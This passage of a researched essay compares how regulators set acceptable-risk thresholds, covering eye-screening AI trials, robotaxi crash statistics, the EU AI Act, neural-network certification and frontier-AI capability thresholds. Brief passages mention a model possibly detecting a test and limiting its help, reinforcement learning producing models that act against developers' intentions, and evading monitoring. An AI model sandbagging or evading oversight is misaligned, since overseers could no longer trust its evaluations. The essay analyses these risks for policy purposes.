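Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best if doctors find the damage early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in medicine that could diagnose without a clinician checking the result. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

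The FDA relied partly on a trial with 900 patients at 10 American clinics, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Expert readers graded separate, more detailed photographs to determine who had the disease. The researchers set goals in advance for sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. For each, they also set a lower level that the trial had to rule out.

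| | Level to rule out | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and passed the trial. The confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial showed that sensitivity was above 75% but not that it was above 85%. At the same observed sensitivity, the researchers would have needed roughly 900 patients with the disease to show a sensitivity above 85%.

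Forty patients had no expert grading. Even if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a confidence interval starting at 76.7%. That estimate is below the goal, but the interval still excludes 75%.

Abràmoff and colleagues explain the numbers only by saying that the goals reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. They call sensitivity the safety criterion, since a false alarm just leads to an examination by a specialist. It is therefore odd that the level to rule out was lower for sensitivity than for specificity.

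A better justification compares the software with what happens without it. In earlier studies, eye doctors detected 33% to 73% of cases, judged against the same grading scale. If only half of patients see a doctor, and that doctor detects 73% of cases, a little over a third of all cases are found. If 1,000 patients used the software and 240 had the disease, the same proportion as in the trial, it would miss about 31 of them and refer about 71 healthy people. Although imperfect, that is a good result compared with patients never having an examination.

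The FDA has not adopted a general pass mark since then. Its rule for retinal software requires companies to measure sensitivity and specificity but sets no minimum for either. In draft guidance on AI devices from January 2025, the agency asks for confidence intervals and results for different groups of patients, but again sets no minimum. Companies design each trial with the agency's advice. For example, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of a rival system in more than 1,200 patients. Setting goals case by case lets the FDA take into account the disease and the alternatives, but it should publish its reasons so outsiders can tell whether rival products face the same standard.

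### Software that changes after approval

A trial tests one version of the software. An outside firm locked IDx-DR before its trial began, so its maker could not improve it during the trial. When the maker later paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new study in 2023, with FDA advice on the endpoints (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*).

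Requiring a new trial for every update would discourage companies from fixing known weaknesses. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, the plan describes each change, assesses the risks, and sets out how the company will test the change and what result the change must achieve. The company can then make those changes without a new application, but it needs one for changes outside the plan.

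Repeated testing can let a bad model pass by chance, the same problem that arises when the valve maker submits only its one clean run. If each retrained version is just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing, a company that tests 20 of them, each on fresh data, has a 64% chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence after each failure.

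### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as people. Both were then at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, the distance needed for 95% confidence is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

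To show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet of 100 self-driving cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles per hour for about 12.5 years without a death. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing this test. A test that allows for some deaths needs far more driving. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer, which would take 100 cars about 500 years.

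Driverless Future argues that this calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since several people can die in one crash. Using its figures, this would raise the required distance by about 9%, to roughly 300 million miles. Either way, Kalra and Paddock were right that no company could drive that far before releasing its cars. Injuries are much more common, so a fleet could show that it matches the rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one.

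### What the crash records show

The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's figure, but the record includes a crash in which someone died. At the US rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over that distance, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

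It does have enough to compare injuries. The intervals below follow from the number of crashes, treating the human rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

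The human rate is an estimate, however. Waymo takes it from police records in the same cities, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. For the comparison of all injuries, Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that assumption, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The choice of city matters more, because the human benchmark is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.0 in Phoenix.

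In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the evidence was inconclusive. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo publishes the data needed to check its results, though it quoted a journalist who agreed that outsiders should do more of the analysis.

In July the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published such an analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people often don't report crashes. The researchers therefore judged which of the robotaxi crashes a person would probably have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes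 than human drivers. This estimate is based on 64 Waymo crashes, which gives an interval of about 59% to 75%, before allowing for errors of judgement. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

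This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver in the places where they operate. It does not cover driving in snow, and Waymo leaves motorways out of its comparison. The reduction also varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Average drivers may also be the wrong comparison for a taxi. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's professional drivers, but the researchers later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data. It had found that Waymo's cars had serious crashes 1.5 times as often (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*), based on three Waymo crashes. With so few crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4,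 allowing for chance alone. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in one of the three, a car travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of traffic and pushed another car into an empty, stationary Waymo. Professional drivers are still a sensible benchmark, but someone needs to collect reliable data on them.

### Which human driver?

"Safer than the average driver" is the easiest standard to check, because police already count crashes. But the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as careful drivers. The average crash rate is then 1.45 times the careful drivers' rate. A careful driver who switched to a robotaxi 20% safer than average would face a 16% higher crash rate than before.

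Supporters of a low safety threshold answer that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. But as with the Dutch dikes, the policy that prevents the most harm overall can leave some people at greater risk than before.

Britain chose a higher standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes to match the safety of such drivers and require nothing stricter. The department argues that nobody has defined a stricter standard in measurable terms, and that going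 beyond international rules would delay the benefits. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

Nobody records how many miles careful and competent drivers cover, so their crash rate is unknown. Waymo instead simulates an alert, unimpaired driver and compares how well that driver and its own car avoid a collision. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes safety researcher Philip Koopman's argument that a careful driver also adapts to the situation, which this comparison leaves out. After a robotaxi crash near a school in Santa Monica, Koopman's standard would cover whether the car was driving cautiously enough for a chaotic drop-off, as well as how fast it braked.

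The British draft therefore sets out ten principles for how the cars should behave, the first of which is to obey traffic law and the Highway Code (Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The department assumes that a car that behaves like a careful and competent driver will be as safe as one. That is less certain for software than for people. An examiner can assume that a learner who recognises one lorry will recognise the next, but software may fail to recognise a lorry in an unusual colour or at an unusual angle that the test never included. The Act's yearly review of how the cars perform is therefore essential. The consultation was due to run until September 2026, and the full framework is expected in late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, 2026).

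A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*). Manufacturers must provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", and an official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The Department for Transport quotes the text as also requiring, as a general concept, that systems be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

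The UN rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. This approach resembles the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but HSE combines that duty with numerical limits on individual risk. Without such a limit, much depends on how hard the approving authority questions the manufacturer's argument.

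Regulators need more than one standard. Before release, self-driving vehicles have driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of crash rates, so regulators can test whether they drive carefully and competently. After release, regulators can check whether the fleet crashes less often than human drivers and restrict it if it doesn't.

### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". They must also test each system against probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. The Act gives no figure for either requirement. A single figure could hardly suit both recruitment software and a medical scanner, but developers choose the thresholds themselves and, in many cases, certify that their own systems meet them.

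Technical standards were supposed to provide more detail, but the European standards bodies fell behind schedule. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to ERTICO.

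### Certifying a neural network by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to put a number on acceptable risk. A public authority first fixes the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. For an emergency braking system, those conditions might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The developer then runs a statistical test, which needs no access to the inside of the network:

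1. Take a real image that the network classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian, and make many random variations of it.
2. For each variation, record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal curve, and rescale them if they don't.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause a failure.
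5. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the total is below the authority's limit. After an update, the developer can run the same test again.

Separating the two stages is the best part of the proposal, because the authority has to make the value judgement openly and the developer can't adjust the limit after seeing the results. But the test cannot support the limit in Levy and Perl's braking example, which is aviation's one in a billion per hour. They present the example as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate.

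One obstacle is the margin in the last step. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for n images and a confidence level of 1 − α gives

margin = √[ln(1/α) / 2n]

With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, the margin is 1.5%, so the test could not show a failure rate below 1.5% even if it found no failures. A margin of one in a billion would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take more than 70 years to test at a billion images a second. The zero-failure rule would need 4.6 billion images, far fewer but still a huge number of realistic, independent scenes.

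Assuming a normal curve is another weak point. A result six standard deviations above the average has a probability of 1 in a billion on a normal curve, but about 1 in 50,000 on a logistic curve, which has a similar shape near the middle. A few thousand samples would rarely include a result that extreme, so they can't show which curve is correct that far from the average. Building engineers face the same problem with the strength of beams.

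Levy and Perl cite encouraging checks of the method. On small networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations. In a test of a language model with random typing errors, the scores didn't follow a normal curve, but the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That error is small enough for a limit of 1%, but it is 1.7 million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

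Random variations can also miss a rare combination that always causes a failure, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. Real conditions are also correlated. At sunset, for example, every car approaching the same junction may face the same glare. And a very low failure rate under random noise is no evidence that a system is secure, because an attacker would search for a variation that causes a failure instead of choosing one at random.

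The test also starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary photographs, the test doesn't count those failures. A certificate would need to include this basic error rate, or it could make a dangerous system look safe.

A regulator could keep the first stage and use a simpler test for more modest limits. Suppose it requires a braking system to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in specified conditions. If the system completed 2,995 independent, realistic trials without a miss, the developer could show with 95% confidence that it met the limit, without assuming a normal curve. The eye-screening trial similarly counted the software's mistakes on real patients and compared them with levels set in advance.

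## Can general-purpose AI be held to a risk threshold?

An emergency braking system fails when it misses a pedestrian. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and carries out tasks online, so there is no single kind of failure to count. Some of the harms that worry regulators most, such as a biological attack that kills millions, also have no modern record to estimate a rate from. Developers have therefore mostly set limits on what their models can do, without stating how much risk they would accept.

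### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold for a general-purpose model would combine a size of harm with a probability. For example, the rule might be that releasing the model must not raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help, that triggers safeguards or stops a release. Developers can test for that ability before release, but the risk is harder to estimate because it also depends on who uses the model and how well the victims defend themselves.

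In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability matters only if it leads to harm. If a company picks a capability threshold without deciding how much harm it will accept, nobody can tell whether the threshold is too strict or too lax. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk its finished model poses is acceptable.

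Estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds indirectly. A company first states how much risk it would accept. It then works out how a model could cause harm, and estimates which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, and the company relies mainly on them when it decides whether to release a model, with the risk threshold as a secondary consideration.

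American nuclear regulators similarly use a limit on core damage as a proxy for the risk to a plant's neighbours. This works because engineers can calculate, at least roughly, how a damaged core leads to deaths. The equivalent calculation for AI is the weakest part of the scheme.

Koessler and colleagues give a smaller role to the amount of computing used in training. It is a poor guide to risk, but it is easy to measure and known early, so it can pick out models that need a closer look. The EU's AI Act uses it this way, classifying models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk.

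### What developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless they were adequately reduced. The companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or safeguards, and most chose capabilities. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording that three leading developers were using by July 2026:

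| Developer | Lower threshold for biological weapons | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | None |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
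| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |

None of these contains a number. The developers have described roughly what a tester should look for, but unlike the valve buyer, they have not specified a tolerable rate of harm or a confidence level.

Vague wording has already made thresholds hard to apply. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model passed the lower biological threshold. A higher threshold covers help with weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic wrote that, on a very literal reading, "many models already" give significant help of that kind, and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic was candid about the problem, but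 a threshold offers little protection if the developer can reinterpret it after seeing the result.

Differences between companies' policies also matter in practice. Two models released in April 2026 were the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" risk under its framework, so it added safeguards and a programme for vetted users. Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks as a category from its policy two months earlier. It could still restrict its model voluntarily, but no written threshold required it to.

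*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits.

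The researchers all worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the model framework behind the criteria, so the overall scores partly measure agreement with its views. They also scored what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. The low marks for risk tolerance are harder to dismiss, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a limit. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying each other. However, that company would still score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk.

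Even a company with a clear limit would be choosing a risk for people who had no say in it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, and point to public consultation like the one the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used for its safety goals.

### What governments require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, define the harm that developers must guard against. According to Anterola and colleagues, both cover risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The California figures apply to a single incident. These definitions are only half of a risk threshold because they give a size of harm without a probability. HSE's limit for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of once in 5,000 years.

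California's law does not require any particular capability threshold either. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it. Breaches are easier to identify when the framework is precise, which gives developers an incentive to keep their thresholds vague.

Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must normally set measurable tiers for each serious risk, defined at least partly by capabilities, and explain why the risk would be acceptable. They must allow a safety margin and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional. The code therefore requires developers to justify a limit but lets them choose its level.

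The United States also has a White House accord on AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says developers agreed under it to establish standards and best practices to improve safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Such standards could make companies much more careful without setting a limit on acceptable risk.

### Putting a figure on cyberattacks

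Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the companies' wording into expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt one type of attack 10,000 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected annual harm is $100 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm becomes $192 million, so the model adds $92 million. The model's total added harm is the sum of these increases across all types of attack.

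The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On the paper's assumptions, letting anyone pay to use a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. Restricting access to vetted customers would reduce this, and the paper asks how far access by criminals would have to fall to bring the added harm below $1 billion. All the figures scale with the starting estimate:

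| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | Harm added by open access | Criminal access that keeps added harm below $1 billion, as a share of open access |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $14 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $68 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $136 billion | 0.7% |

The conclusion that open access adds more than $1 billion holds in every row, but it depends on the paper's other inputs, including how much the model helps each kind of attacker, which Anterola and colleagues describe as their own illustrative assumptions. The paper also leaves out defenders' use of AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most advanced. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from those crimes, the total added harm would fall to about $31 billion.

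The $1 billion limit is more questionable than the arithmetic. California's figure refers to one disastrous incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small frauds. As Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, exceeding $1 billion on this measure doesn't mean that a model would cause the kind of catastrophe covered by the law. $1 billion is also only 0.2% of the estimated cost of existing cybercrime, a change far too small to detect. Many useful technologies would probably fail such a test, so a fair judgement would also need to count their benefits.

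The paper proposes extra safeguards for any model whose success rate in the 32-step simulation is distinguishable from zero, a trigger that does not depend on these sums. Anterola and colleagues chose it partly because a boundary between none and some is easier to agree on than a figure such as 5%. That is sensible, but it departs from Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds.

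The trigger also needs more testing than the models have had. To avoid relying on a single lucky run, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval the paper uses, one success in any number of attempts is enough to meet that requirement, so how strict the rule is depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of showing no success in 10 attempts, but only a 5% chance in 59. The paper lists several earlier models with success rates below 5% because they failed all of their 10 or 15 attempts. By the zero-failure rule, 10 failed attempts show only that the rate is below 26%.

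### Where the data run out

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but conclude that the evidence is too limited to support a number. Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to check their estimates against police reports and victim surveys, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost no modern record. Experts therefore have to guess the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success.

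An attack also requires several steps, and a model may help with only some of them. Suppose three steps have success rates of 50%, 10% and 2%, so that all three succeed once in 1,000 attempts. Perfect advice on the first step would only double that rate, while raising the last from 2% to 20% would multiply it by ten. Existing tests mostly measure relevant knowledge, on which models already score very well. The tests provide much less evidence about practical laboratory work, which has been a bigger obstacle. Anterola and colleagues warn that better design software and automated laboratories are starting to remove this obstacle too.

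Anthropic has tried to measure the whole process by comparing the plans people write with and without a model's help. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just below the threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the true figure for Opus 4.5 could easily have been above 2. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. This may have been chance, or the model may have detected that it was being tested and limited its help.

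For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the pace of progress rather than an estimate of harm, one that all three companies' policies could accommodate. A model would cross it by making AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months, which amounts to at least 15 months of normal progress in three. The drawback is that the threshold is crossed only after the acceleration has happened.

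It also requires a reliable measure of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the research organisation METR, report that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. Developers defend their releases partly by showing that a model's abilities, and so its risks, are below some limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that a test no longer shows where a model's abilities end once the model gets nearly everything right. Capability thresholds are therefore easier to check than risk thresholds only if someone keeps writing harder tests.

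### How far the comparison with engineering holds

Aviation's limit of one in a billion began with a count of accidents, and AI has no comparable record. Four years without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance of one is below about 53%, and even that assumes the latest models are no more dangerous than the first. Nuclear engineers also had few accidents to count, but they could observe how often pumps and valves failed and combine those rates to estimate the risk of an accident. Simulated cyberattacks give AI researchers some figures of this kind, but most of the figures for biological attacks are still missing.

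Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into the usual risk calculations, because pumps fail by accident but an attacker keeps trying until something works. If a filter lets through 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker can then tell others which wording worked.

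But nuclear plants face saboteurs too. Without relying on a probability of attack, American regulators describe an attacking force and require each plant to be able to defeat it. AI developers could similarly specify an attacker's skills, budget and time, and hire people to act as that attacker.

An aircraft's certificate covers a particular design, but AI companies update their models frequently. A model can also become more capable after testing without any update, if users let it work for longer. In the network simulation, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Developers can allow for these changes by testing with large token budgets, leaving a safety margin and repeating the tests, much as medical software companies now agree plans for updates with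 the FDA. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can modify it and remove its safeguards, so the threshold has to cover the versions others could make.

Copies of a model share its flaws. Suppose a company runs a million copies, and each has a one in a million chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each year. If they all come from the same flaw, every copy fails at once, on average once in a million years. The expected number of failures is the same, but the second case is much more dangerous because simultaneous failures might overwhelm any response. Aviation has a similar problem with software, but it can ground a whole fleet. An AI company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded.

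Every method in this field works poorly for the largest possible harms. HSE once extended its limit for industrial accidents by lowering the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. If the same rule applied to an accident that killed all 8 billion people alive, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, and no test or calculation could ever show that the risk was that low. Cost-benefit analysis works no better, because its result depends on very small probabilities that nobody can tell apart. At Britain's official value of a prevented fatality, removing a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of killing everyone would be worth about £18 billion a year, but only about £1.8 billion if the chance were 1 in 10 million.

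A limit on individual risk is not enough here either. HSE's limit for members of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would by itself permit a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everybody each year, or about 1% per century.

A new model also benefits its developers and their customers most, while people who have never used one share the danger. Power stations spread benefits and risks unevenly too, but people living near one can usually vote for the government that licenses it, whereas most people exposed to a dangerous model have no such vote.

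These differences don't settle the question, because established industries don't decide everything by probability. Aviation combines its numerical limit with a ban on single failures that would be catastrophic, and American nuclear regulators use their safety goals mainly to check their ordinary rules. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds are only one of several ways to decide what is acceptable, along with ALARP and a duty to use the best available technology.

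An AI regulator could borrow aviation's rule and require that the failure of any single safeguard not be enough to cause a catastrophe. A developer might then need a filter, checks on customers and monitoring for misuse. Like backup pumps, these safeguards would have to be independent. If the same model ran both the filter and the monitoring, one trick might defeat both. Such rules would start with much less evidence behind them than aviation's, which decades of flying have tested, so regulators should expect to revise them often.

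### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text, which developers can measure precisely. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct token, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Stronger models have lower perplexity.

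In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He expected important new abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be.

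Unlike an ordinary test, perplexity doesn't run out of hard questions as models improve. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who prefers it to limits on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it also helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity had three serious drawbacks as a limit.

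He mainly objected that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 versus 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

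OpenAI's data support this objection. Mowshowitz points out that the data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training done after pretraining. Pretraining has since started improving quickly again, so a limit might catch more now than it would have in 2024.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used models with published weights to estimate the size of the gap. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply so directly, because companies facing a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't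 cover.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. They could adjust their training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit meant to improve safety might also push them toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

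Comparing companies is difficult too. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. Model A divides the passage into 100 tokens and model B into 125, so their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Only model B would have crossed a limit of 0.70. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that such an adjustment would be easy.

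It is much harder to say what a given perplexity means for safety. Unlike a limit on core damage, which stands in for a stated risk to a plant's neighbours, a limit on perplexity doesn't correspond to any stated level of risk. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A limit of 0.70 could be far too high or needlessly low, and we couldn't tell which from the measure alone.

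Perplexity is still useful as an early warning, which is how the EU uses computing power. Kaplan would track it alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. If any of these measures could trigger a pause for further checks, companies would find it harder to avoid the limit by improving their models in ways that one measure misses.

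They would also need to agree on when a pause could end. Under Pachocki's proposal, this would depend on better monitoring, such as a successor to current methods of reading a model's written reasoning. But Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is. A valve maker knows before testing starts that 2,995 uses without a failure will be enough, but AI developers have not agreed on an equivalent.
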